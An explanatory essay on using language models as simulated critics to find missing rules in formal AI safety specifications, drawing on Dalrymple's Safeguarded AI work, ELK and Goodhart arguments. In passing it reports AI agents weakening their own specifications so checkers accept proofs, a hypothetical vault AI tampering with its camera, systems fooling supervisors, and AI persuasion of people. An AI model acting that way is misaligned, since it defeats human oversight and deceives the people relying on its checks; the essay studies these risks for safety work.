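# Language models as simulated critics of safety specifications

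## Formal safety specifications and how an outcome can satisfy one and still be wrong

A formal safety specification is a statement in logic or mathematics of what a system must do or never do, precise enough for a computer to check. Engineers write these specifications for aircraft controllers, medical devices and operating systems, and some researchers want them for AI systems too. If the engineers forget something, a system can satisfy the specification and still cause an outcome that they would immediately reject. One proposal for finding these gaps uses a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, to predict how people would react to outcomes that the specification permits. The engineers then treat each predicted objection as a clue to a missing rule.

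### A rule that a computer can check

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write the rule "always stop at red lights" as

□(red_light → stop)

The square means "always" and the arrow means "if … then", so the rule is that whenever the light is red, the car is at a stop. The notation is linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time, such as "eventually" and "until", to ordinary true-or-false logic. To check the rule, a computer needs a record of whether red_light and stop are true at each moment. If the light is red and the car is moving at any moment, the car has broken the rule. Otherwise the rule holds, whatever else happened.

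Even a short rule is easy to get wrong. Alamdari and colleagues also discuss a rule that a business must eventually pay any valid invoice it receives. Paying at once or months later satisfies this rule, but so does paying after forty years, which no supplier would accept. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) starts from a customer-service policy that requires an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) to confirm a user's identity before doing anything else. The formal version has three conditions: the identity check succeeded, the order exists, and the confirmed user owns the order. The English policy has no ownership condition, so an agent could confirm one customer's identity, open another customer's order and still comply with the policy.

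In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. On a single benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The reviewers grade most of their main findings as very uncertain.

### World model, specification and verifier

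To prove in advance that a self-driving car will obey a rule about red lights, engineers need a description of the street as well as the rule. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes an approach to AI safety with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, which for the car would have to cover other vehicles, pedestrians, road layout and weather. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, a bound on the probability that it does not.

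A trajectory is one possible course of events in the world model, including the system's own actions. Let W be the set of trajectories that can occur in the world model with this system running, S the set that satisfy the specification, and A the set that its authors and the people affected would accept. The verifier's job is to prove W ⊆ S, meaning that every trajectory in W is also in S. People want real events to stay inside A. The proof ensures this only if real events stay inside W and the trajectories in W that satisfy the specification are acceptable, and it doesn't establish either condition.

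Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound that accounts for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this bound is about 37%, so the world model has to be very accurate. But the bound only concerns whether the system satisfies the specification, so even a high value doesn't assure a good outcome if the specification is bad.

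Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of producing a safety specification by how much safety each would give if it worked, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts). Human judges going by intuition are level 1. Hand-written logic is level 3 when it covers a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise, and level 6 when it is comprehensive. Specifications that use learned concepts are level 4. Their top layer is still logic, but neural networks supply the meaning of terms such as "pedestrian".

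Using simulated reactions to repair specifications can make sense, even though people's intuitive objections are near the bottom of this ranking and specifications are higher up. Intuitions are a poor guarantee, but they can give the specification's writers leads to investigate.

### What a perfect proof leaves untouched

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification expresses what people want. The software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished them in 1984 with two questions, quoted in *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026): are we "building the product right", and are we "building the right product"? *Product Validation*, part of NASA's guidance for engineers, describes systems that pass verification and then fail validation. The remedies are redesign and negotiation with the customer, but sometimes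 the project ends there.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give a minimal example. Someone wants a program that sorts a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order, but not to contain the same items as the input. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets the specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. Their benchmark includes 182 cases in which the code passes verification but the formal contract (the statement of what a program needs and guarantees) does not match the English requirement.

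Better proving does not help with this, as a recent case in mathematics shows. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four criteria. Software did most of the checking, and confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib, the community's library of mathematics written in Lean. But the first criterion is that Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and for that the communities rely on experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated formula, name it TheRiemannHypothesis, and prove something else.

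People who write a safety specification usually have no agreed statement of their intent to check the formula against, and may only discover what they wanted when they see an outcome they hate. The problem is worse if an AI agent writes the specification for its own work. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such an agent can restrict the inputs to an easy case, or add a rule that asserts the desired result, and the checker will still accept the proof.

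Verification is still useful. The developers of seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system), report no functional-correctness defects in its verified code since they completed the main proof in 2009. They continue to test that code, partly to confirm that the kernel does what they intended as well as what they specified, which they call testing the specification.

### Four kinds of hole

A specification has a hole if it allows an outcome that its authors or the people affected would reject. The red-light rule illustrates four of the ways holes arise.

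| Kind of hole | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing rule | The car stops at every red light and hits a pedestrian on green. |
| Proxy that comes apart from its target | The software counts the car as stopped when its wheels stop turning, so a car skidding through the junction with locked wheels complies. |
| Wrong assumption about the world | The world model assumes that traffic lights always work. In a power cut no light is red, and the car drives straight through. |
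| Conflict between rules | An ambulance comes up behind the car at a red light, and another rule requires the car to make way. |

The best-known real case of a missing rule is in Wi-Fi. When a device joins a protected network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved this handshake secure, and it went 14 years without a known weakness. Then *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which resets counters that the encryption depends on. The proofs had established that the key stays private and that both parties are who they claim to be. Both results still hold under the attack, but the proofs did not cover when a device should install the key. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the formal verification company Galois, adds that this limit was intentional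 and that the danger is in people assuming a proof covers more than it does.

The Wi-Fi case could also belong under the world model, because a rule against installing a key twice is useless if the model doesn't represent key installation. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) presents the first model detailed enough to detect the attack and the first security argument for the repaired protocol. The four kinds can therefore overlap, and one repair may need both a new rule and a more detailed world model.

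People use proxies because the concepts they care about are hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues give "harm" as an example. Engineers can often find a measure that tracks harm in normal situations, but that measure may become unreliable once a capable system starts optimising for it. This is Goodhart's law. In AI training it shows up as reward hacking, where a system scores well on an automatic measure without doing the intended task. The proxy has to be more accurate as the system becomes more capable.

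There is good evidence from software that wrong assumptions can cause formally verified systems to fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results. They found none in the verified protocols in more than eight months of looking. The bugs occurred at the interfaces between verified code and everything else, including the specification itself, and came from violated assumptions. The developers of seL4 report the same pattern, with small defects in the boot code and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers.

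Conflicts between rules are different because a computer can often detect them, by finding a situation in which no action satisfies every rule. The difficulty is deciding how to resolve them. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority. The order determines whether the rule about the ambulance takes priority over the rule about the red light, but whoever writes the rulebook has to choose that order and can choose badly.

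### What a simulated critic does

Schneier and Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), argue that nobody can list every caveat to a request. A friend sent for coffee does not come back with a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger, even though no one ruled these out. People get by because a reasonable person can make a reasonable guess. Schneier and Raghavan want to hold AI systems to the same standard, and they think applying it requires human judgment.

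A simulated critic is a language model meant to supply some of that judgment by predicting how a person or group would react to a described outcome. The model's own assessment of the outcome doesn't matter. It might rate a hospital robot that wakes patients at four in the morning to take their temperature as acceptable, and still correctly predict that the patients will be furious.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention in passing that one could define harm by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. That would put predicted judgments inside the specification, and the verifier would have to rely on them. In the more modest proposal discussed here, the critic stays outside the specification, its objections go to the people who write it, and the specification remains logic that people can read.

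Discussions of the idea tend to run together three jobs:

- producing candidate outcomes, meaning trajectories that satisfy the specification and might be bad;
- predicting how people would react to them;
- proposing the rule that would exclude the bad ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that AI systems could suggest specifications, critique them, or generate cases where two candidates differ. These jobs should be kept separate because a system can fail at one and succeed at another. Suppose the specification in the ambulance example contains only the red-light rule. Even a critic that predicts human reactions perfectly will miss the problem if nobody generates a trajectory in which an ambulance arrives. If the critic does see that trajectory and correctly predicts outrage, someone still has to write the new rule, and "cars may cross on red when an ambulance is behind them" would let cars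 drive into pedestrians.

The jobs also differ in how far their results can be checked. A computer can confirm that a candidate outcome satisfies the specification and is possible in the world model. For a proposed rule, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists several checks, including whether the rule is well formed, whether any behaviour can satisfy it, and whether it traces back to a stated requirement. The paper proposes using large models to help draft specifications and spot missing assumptions, but never as authorities on whether the result is right. The only way to confirm a predicted reaction is to ask the people concerned, which simulating them is largely meant to avoid.

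### Precision and recall

Recall and precision describe how useful a critic is. Recall is the share of real holes it finds, and precision is the share of its objections that point to real holes. A critic that objects to everything has perfect recall but is useless, because the authors would have to investigate every complaint.

The *claimcheck* experiments show how the two interact, although the model there compared an English requirement with a formal contract rather than predicting anyone's reaction. With a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, wrongly disputed 20% of the good contracts in one of the programming languages tested. It also missed a quarter of the cases where the error was in the English requirement. Its recall across all the defective cases works out to about 88%. Amster and colleagues got better results when one model translated the contract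 back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model then compared that translation with the requirement.

About half of the cases in that test were defective, and roughly four in five of the simple judge's objections were correct. Real specifications may have far fewer defects. If only 50 contracts in 1,000 were defective, the same judge would catch 44 of them and raise 190 false alarms, so fewer than one in five of its objections would be correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the effort of checking false alarms compares with the harm a missed defect could cause. For a system that could kill people, it may be worth reading four bad objections to find one good one.

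Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the holes in a specification that is in actual use. Researchers can measure it only by planting holes themselves or by using an old specification whose holes have since been found.

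## The case for using simulated reactions to find missing safety rules

David Dalrymple ("davidad"), a software engineer and the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, stated the proposal most clearly in *A list of core AI safety problems* in August 2023. The list gives the solution he hopes for to each problem. One problem is that a superintelligent system could fool the people supervising it. Dalrymple's answer is that people should audit formal specifications instead of judging plans by their apparent consequences. They would use human feedback about simulated consequences "only to identify potentially forgotten formal safety properties".

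In that sentence, the consequences are simulated and the people are real. A line later, Dalrymple extends the argument to "human feedback (or models thereof)", which covers language models used as simulated critics. His argument is about what happens if the feedback plays this limited role, and it doesn't show that a model of human feedback would be accurate.

### Feedback that nobody optimises for

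Developers commonly train language models to produce outputs that people rate highly. But a rating only measures how good an output looks. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful and also looks better to reviewers than any sound plan. Picking a plan at random gives a harmful one 0.1% of the time, while searching through 5,000 plans and keeping the highest-rated one gives a harmful one more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). This can happen without any intention to deceive, and a more powerful search makes the problem worse.

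In Dalrymple's scheme, the search for plans never uses the ratings. It looks for a plan that does the task and satisfies the specification, and people's reactions only affect which rules the specification contains. A plan that fools people might still turn up, but the search doesn't favour it for fooling them. This is a fairly narrow claim about selection. The search still optimises hard against the specification, so any gap in it matters a great deal. Reactions also influence the plans indirectly, through the rules, and sceptics reply that repeated patching selects for gaps nobody notices.

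The scheme's second search looks for outcomes that satisfy the specification but that people would hate. If a simulated critic guides this search, the search will also exploit the critic's mistakes, but mostly false alarms, where the critic predicts outrage and real people wouldn't mind. Engineers lose some time checking these. When the critic misses an outcome that would make people furious, the specification is no worse than it was before. So a critic does little damage as long as people check its objections and nobody treats a lack of objections as evidence of safety.

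Dalrymple (2024) similarly argues in *Safeguarded AI* that finding a problem when testing an AI model gives confidence that the problem exists, while finding none gives very little confidence that the model is safe. He adds that human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, cannot try everything and that their work scales badly. A language model can look at far more cases than a panel of people, although it can't try everything either.

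### Why not use the predictions directly?

In an earlier post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), Dalrymple, writing as davidad, argues against replacing the specification with a controller that has a model's predictions of people's objections built in. He says people's informal judgments are "buggy and inconsistent" because they vary between people, within one person, and between scenarios that ought to count as the same. He compares formal specifications to laws, which set increasingly formal limits on what counts as definitely bad and which he credits with much of the historical reduction in bad things.

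Dalrymple and colleagues add a technical reason. Even with infinite data, most kinds of data about people's choices are compatible with several sets of preferences. The learned model of those preferences is also usually hard to inspect. Engineers can read a rule about water pressure and argue about it, which is much harder to do with a neural network's estimate of public anger.

The specification can also be limited in scope. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes specifying the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than everything people value. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, gives his comparison with hearing. You can protect people's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. If safety works the same way, a critic only has to help find missing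 limits. That is still a hypothesis for powerful systems, and Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky.

Dalrymple expects people to be able to audit the requirements because these are generally much simpler than the engineering plans that meet them. He admits in a 2022 post that people are bad at evaluating formal statements, even ones only a few hundred lines long. Code review gives him hope, because he says at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase. But code reviewers mostly check what has been written, so people reviewing a specification the same way could miss a rule that was left out. This is a good reason to show them outcomes as well as formulas.

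### How the idea developed

The core of the idea is already in the 2022 post, which describes "elicitors", AI services that help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some elicitors would take a more adversarial role, generating trajectories that satisfy the current requirements but that people would strongly disapprove of. Other services would generate trajectories that the world model permits but that people would find very surprising as descriptions of reality. The two are useful together because a disturbing outcome can come from a missing rule or from a mistake about how the world works.

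Dalrymple wrote in a comment that several people should understand, review, discuss and sign off on the formal requirements. He had no strong objection to using AI assistants to draft them, but he felt strongly that automated red-teamers should search them for holes.

In their 2024 framework paper, Dalrymple and colleagues say less about human reactions, but they mention that AI could find cases where two candidate specifications differ. A computer can search for trajectories that one draft allows and the other forbids, so the critic, or a person, only has to judge which draft is right in each case. Comparing drafts can't reveal gaps that both share, and two drafts by the same team may well share some.

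By then the idea was part of Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, called in his 2024 programme thesis for interfaces for reviewing sample trajectories, red-teaming, and "developing new safety specifications in light of shortfalls". ARIA offered £14.2 million for these interfaces and the software behind them in a 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*.

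Version 2.0 of the thesis, from May 2026, makes this work more central. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann argues that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. One of the thesis's aims, "Auditing", is to give people justified confidence in these by "surfacing edge cases, counterexamples, hidden assumptions". Related aims are to help people articulate tacit knowledge and to revise specifications as they learn more. A separate strand of research is about how specifications can come close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection. According to Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the software company HASH leads the work on how people and AI agents write and audit specifications together.

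A simulated critic is one way to pursue the Auditing aim, although the aim doesn't mention predicting people's reactions. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped a planned effort to develop specialised machine learning because he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary capabilities anyway. General models with those capabilities would make a critic easier to try. However, the case for one is weaker in cybersecurity, which the programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, now gives as the main focus for applications, because a simulated member of the public would find little to object to in a rule about memory access in a phone's software. Critics are more useful where outcomes directly affect people, as in the medical devices and water operations that Ammann lists as possible applications.

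There is little practical experience to go on. Dalrymple estimated in 2023 that his overall plan was about 30% likely to work in time. About two years after Kolly and Segerie published their explanation, one of them wrote a review that named the complete lack of prototypes as the main concern. These doubts are mostly about the larger plan, which needs a formal model of much of the world. Engineers could try a simulated critic on an ordinary controller with a modest world model, and would learn something even if the rest of the plan failed.

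### The procedure

Dalrymple and Ammann describe the purpose of the audit more than its mechanics. One way of filling in the steps is as follows.

1. **Sample.** A simulator runs the system in the world model many times and keeps the trajectories that satisfy the specification. It should favour unusual ones, because the authors have probably already thought about the typical ones.
2. **Group.** Software puts similar trajectories together, so that nobody has to read thousands of versions of the same event.
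3. **Describe.** A language model turns each group into a few plain sentences about what happens and to whom.
4. **Predict.** The critic predicts how people in several different positions would react, and gives a reason for each objection.
5. **Check.** The objections go to the specification's authors and, where possible, to people like those whose reactions the critic predicted. They decide which objections are real.
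6. **Repair.** The authors write a rule that excludes the bad outcome, or correct the world model. The verifier then checks the system again.
7. **Repeat.** The simulator samples from what the new specification allows.

People make the decisions in steps 5 and 6 and can reject anything the critic suggests, but they have less control over what reaches them. If a group contains 500 harmless trajectories and three terrible ones, a description of a typical member will leave out the terrible ones. The wording also matters, because the critic is much more likely to object to "homes in the northern zone had no water" than to "the controller reduced flow to the northern zone", even though both could describe the same event. Dalrymple warned in a 2022 post that reading a language model's output cannot replace understanding the formal representation, since the output is often untrue. A sensible precaution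 is to attach a few of the original trajectories to each description, including the most extreme ones in the group.

### An invented example: a water network

Suppose a utility uses software to control the pumps and valves in a town's water network. The safety specification has one rule, which applies to every tank:

□(minimum ≤ level ≤ maximum)

The tanks run low on hot summer nights. The controller keeps them in range by closing the valve to a hillside district from one until five in the morning, which leaves the district without water for four hours. The verifier still proves, correctly, that every tank stays within its limits.

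The engineers sample 100,000 trajectories that satisfy the rule, and software sorts them into 200 groups according to which valves close, when, and for how long. In one group, the taps and hydrants in the hillside district run dry from one to five on hot nights. The critic predicts that most residents would sleep through it and barely care, but that a parent preparing a bottle at three in the morning would be angry and a fire officer would be alarmed about the hydrants. It also predicts that a water engineer would object, because pipes that lose pressure can draw in dirty groundwater through leaks. If the engineers had asked only about the average resident, they might have missed the problem.

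Suppose that 10 of the 200 groups contain real holes. With 80% recall, the critic flags 8 of them. With a 10% false-alarm rate, it also flags 19 of the 190 harmless groups.

| | Critic objects | Critic doesn't object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hole | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No hole | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

The engineers investigate 27 groups and find 8 holes, so the critic's precision is about 30%. If they had picked 27 groups at random, they would have expected to find one or two holes. At half an hour per group, they spend about 14 hours instead of the 100 it would take to investigate every group, a difference that could determine whether a small team does the audit at all.

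The two missed holes are still there. Only about 1.2% of the groups without an objection contain a hole, compared with 5% of all the groups at the start, but one of those two holes could be the most serious of the ten. As with the ambulance, the critic also can't object to an outcome that isn't in the sample, such as contaminated water if the world model has no variable for water quality.

After talking to the fire service, the engineers add a rule that the pressure in every district must always stay above a minimum. They may first have to add pressure to the world model if it includes only tanks and valves. When they repeat the procedure, the controller keeps the pressure up at the sensor where the main pipe enters the district, but houses at the top of the hill get only a trickle. The new rule used the sensor reading as a proxy for pressure throughout the district, and the critic has another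 chance to catch the problem. On the hottest nights, the controller may be unable to satisfy both the tank rule and the pressure rule, and the town would have to choose between rationing water and accepting emptier tanks.

### Modelling people without helping a system manipulate them

The critic in the water example needs detailed knowledge of how parents, fire officers and engineers react. Dalrymple wants the world model to contain very little such knowledge because of concerns about manipulation.

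To discourage AI systems from seizing power, *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes penalising a plan if it makes the world diverge from the course a model predicts it would take if no powerful AI system acted. But a system could reduce its penalty by controlling people so that they behave exactly as the model predicts. Dalrymple therefore proposes giving the model a high degree of Knightian uncertainty about human decisions, which means that it allows a wide range of behaviour without assigning probabilities. The penalty then depends on the largest divergence in that range. He argues that this makes leaving people alone the most effective way to keep the penalty down.

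Dalrymple and colleagues reach a similar design by different reasoning. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both very accurate and easy to understand, and they note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing each person's possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check the specification against all of them. In the water network, night-time demand could be anything from zero to the most the pipes can carry. The controller couldn't rely on frightening residents into using less water, because the model would contain no link between messages and demand.

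The computer engineer Wei Dai challenged the plan in the comments on Dalrymple's list. One catastrophe Dai worries about is that "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane", a phrase that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* also quotes. Dai thinks it may be impossible to specify this catastrophe formally without first specifying human values or settling how to do philosophy. Without one of these, it is unclear how anyone could check whether an AI system's argument is persuading people of something wrong.

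Dalrymple replied that his design avoids the accidental version of this problem. The only argument the superintelligent system may offer is a proof that its proposed controller satisfies the specification in the world model. All arguments about what is good take place earlier, while people are drafting the specification, and those people should use only AI assistants that are not smarter than humans. He conceded that someone could still deliberately misuse the design by replacing the uncertainty about human behaviour with a detailed model of how people's nervous systems respond to language. The resulting controller would probably try to persuade people once it was running.

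In a follow-up comment, a reader asked how Dalrymple would define divergence. Any useful system has many small effects on the future, so the penalty has to permit those and still rule out propaganda. Another reader replied but admitted to not answering the question directly. The missing definition is a serious gap in the plan, although it concerns the penalty more than the critic.

Engineers can use both the critic and the agnostic world model if they keep them separate. They use the critic while drafting the specification, to produce objections for people to read, and then search for a controller using only the world model and the finished specification. This separation also limits what the new rules can refer to. A rule such as "Residents must not be angry" would force engineers to put a model of anger into the world model, and a controller could then satisfy the rule by soothing people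 or keeping them uninformed. The rule "Every district must have water pressure above the minimum" addresses the same complaint without requiring them to model psychology.

The proof does not enforce this separation, which depends on how the engineers set up their work. The critic adds little to the risk of misuse, since language models that predict human reactions are already widely available and anyone determined to could connect one to a planner. Dalrymple's condition that drafting assistants be no smarter than humans looks harder to meet. Ammann writes that AI systems already code at superhuman levels in narrow settings, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". An assistant that argues better than the engineers could talk them out of a rule they need. It would be safer to let the critic submit only short objections that people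 can check with a fire officer or a resident, and to give it no say in removing rules.

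## The case against relying on simulated reactions

People can accept things that harm them when the harm is hidden, slow or too technical to notice. A simulated critic that accurately predicts their reactions will not object either.

### A perfect critic repeats people's mistakes

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, analyses a closely related problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera.

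The predictor must in some sense have worked out that the diamond is gone, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training uses simple cases in which people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases:

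- A **direct translator** reports what the predictor has worked out.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only when the video would fool people, which is when the diamond's owner most needs a correct answer. If the people labelling the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

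Giving the labellers more knowledge helps only up to a point. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and someone plans a theft using number 9. An observer who considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, but the planner can label the case correctly. A reporter could still pass this harder test by imitating an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would then miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and rewarded 32, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

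Christiano and colleagues are reasoning about the worst case, so they argue only that training could produce a human simulator, but the developers of a simulated critic are trying to build one. If people would object to 70% of the real holes on reading about them, even a critic that predicts people perfectly has a recall of only 70%. The critic could find more holes by predicting people less accurately, for example by attributing to residents a worry about lead pipes that few of them have.

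Supporters of the proposal can reply that engineers with a formal world model know much more than people watching a camera. In the vault, they could look up the variable for the diamond's location. In the water network, if the model tracks bacteria, a description can include them, and residents who would never have tasted the bacteria will object once they know. The engineers can also ask how a microbiologist would react, or run the critic a hundred times and have it look for a different danger each time.

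This is a good reply for any harm that the world model represents and that somebody would recognise. It also assumes that people can read the model. Christiano and colleagues worry that the model that predicts best might contain nothing corresponding to familiar concepts such as "diamond". That is unlikely with a hand-written model of pumps and valves, but it could easily happen with a world model that a neural network learned from data.

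### What a description leaves out

Even an expert can only react to what the description contains. If a water network has 40 districts and records the pressure in each once a minute, one day produces 57,600 readings. A description of that day might be 60 words long, so a huge number of different days must share it. If one of those days is harmless and another is dangerous, the critic, however intelligent, has to give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one.

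The omissions are also systematic. A language model writing a description tends to keep what usually matters and drop the rest, but an overlooked gap in the specification may well involve something that doesn't usually matter. Suppose the chlorine that keeps the water safe falls to zero in one district for an hour. The model could still truthfully write "Chlorine levels averaged within the normal range," and no reader would object.

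A computer can check each statement in a description against the trajectory, which catches invented facts but not omissions. Letting the critic query the trajectory, for example for the lowest chlorine level in any district at any time, would help because the critic would not depend only on one summary. It could still miss a chlorine problem if it didn't query chlorine levels.

### Patching until the critic has no objections

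Suppose a specification has ten holes and the critic can detect only eight of them. If the engineers fix what it detects and repeat the audit until the audit finds no more, they will have closed eight holes and left two open.

When a simulated critic raises no objections, engineers learn nothing about holes it can't recognise. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a particular hole exists. If the critic has an independent 80% chance of catching the hole in each round, three rounds without an objection lower the probability that it exists to about 0.8%. If the critic can't recognise the hole, it will be silent about it whether or not it exists, so the probability stays at 50% however many rounds they run.

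A recall figure doesn't show whether repeating an audit will find the holes a critic missed. If a specification has ten holes, a critic that misses each one at random one time in five has a recall of 80%, and so does a critic that always catches the same eight and never catches the other two. After three audits, the first critic leaves an average of 0.08 holes undetected, while the second still leaves two.

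The sceptics worry more about what happens when a powerful search then looks for the highest-scoring controller. A hole in the specification is dangerous if it allows a plan that scores better than every sound plan, perhaps because the plan saves money by skipping something people care about. The table shows how likely the search is to settle on such a plan, assuming that each hole independently has the same chance of yielding one. That chance is 10% in a weak search and 90% in a strong one.

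| Search | Open holes | Best plan uses any hole | Best plan uses an invisible hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 (before patching) | 65% | 13% |
| Weak | 2 (after patching) | 19% | 19% |
| Strong | 10 (before patching) | almost 100% | 20% |
| Strong | 2 (after patching) | 99% | 99% |

With a weak search, patching is clearly worthwhile because it cuts the overall risk by more than two thirds and raises the risk from invisible holes only a little. With a strong search, patching barely reduces the overall risk and makes it almost certain that the failure will be one the critic can't recognise. This could be worse than not patching, because people might have noticed one of the other failures in a trial and switched the controller off.

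In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) apply Goodhart's law to the training of general-purpose AI. They argue that strong optimisation can give up much of whatever a measure omits for a tiny gain in the measure. They draw on theorems showing that pushing a measure higher can eventually make the outcome worse if extreme values of the gap between the measure and the real goal are more common than extreme values of the goal. Nobody can calculate in advance where this point is, because nobody can write down the real goal. The theorems cover only certain families of probability distributions, and a controller with a safety specification is a different case from a model in training. But the engineers also can't tell how strong a search their specification will withstand.

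Patching can be defended on two grounds. First, a rule can cover more than the objection that prompted it, so broad rules may close some of the invisible holes by luck. In the water example, a minimum pressure in every district would stop leaking pipes from drawing in dirty groundwater, even if the only predicted complaint had been about dry taps. Second, under a strong search, leaving ten holes open is no safer than leaving two. Someone who takes the table seriously should doubt whether to run the search at all, with or without a critic.

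### Is the critic really not a target?

Dalrymple's case for using feedback only to find forgotten rules assumes that the search for plans never tries to please whoever gives the feedback. The patching argument is consistent with this assumption, since no plan scores higher for escaping the critic's notice. But the engineers have already removed the holes in the specification that the critic notices, so any hole the search finds is likely to be one the critic misses, and the plans end up looking as if they had been selected to fool it.

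How bad this is depends on how developers use the objections. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) distinguishes two uses of an imperfect test for bad AI systems. Training a system to pass the test often destroys the test's value, because the system may learn to pass without becoming any better. If developers instead discard any system that fails and produce a new one by the same process, the test keeps its value. Suppose half of all candidate controllers are sound, and a critic raises no objection to 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. Then about 83% of the controllers that pass are sound.

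Repairing a specification falls somewhere between these two. After each objection, the engineers change the rule that caused it and search again, so some information about the critic's preferences gets into the specification every time. The influence is probably small if people write a dozen general rules over several months. But software that rewrites the rules ten thousand times overnight, until the critic stops objecting, is optimizing them to avoid objections. It might succeed by steering the controller towards outcomes that sound dull when someone describes them.

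*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure afterwards. The same idea suggests keeping some critics in reserve and using their objections only to estimate how many holes are left in the specification, never to write rules. But if the reserve critics have the same blind spots as the others, their lack of objections is no more informative.

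Dalrymple's claim holds if engineers use the simulated critic only to find possible problems to investigate, but not if they also use it to decide when the specification is finished.

### Who can say what people want?

Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, it could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses this example to argue that the user is the only oracle, or source of right answers, for a specification. A model might correctly predict that 90% of people mean the first version, but this user could be one of the other 10%.

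Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, objects to the common practice of having one AI system review code that another wrote. Without a statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check whether the code is consistent with itself and with general knowledge. Zietsman describes this as adding another probabilistic layer to a process that already lacks a definite check.

In a small test, Zietsman planted an error in each of five short programs and had Claude review each program five times. The errors were wrong only by the conventions of a particular profession. Claude caught three of them every time and a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never caught the last, a straight-line estimate of interest rates where bond markets use a logarithmic one. In all five reviews of that program, Claude raised an unrelated worry about sorting and declared the program correct. Zietsman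 had to repeat the test with neutral comments in the code, because the original comments stated the conventions and gave Claude a specification to check against. In a later test, where the error swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, Claude insisted in every review that the swapped figures were the official rules.

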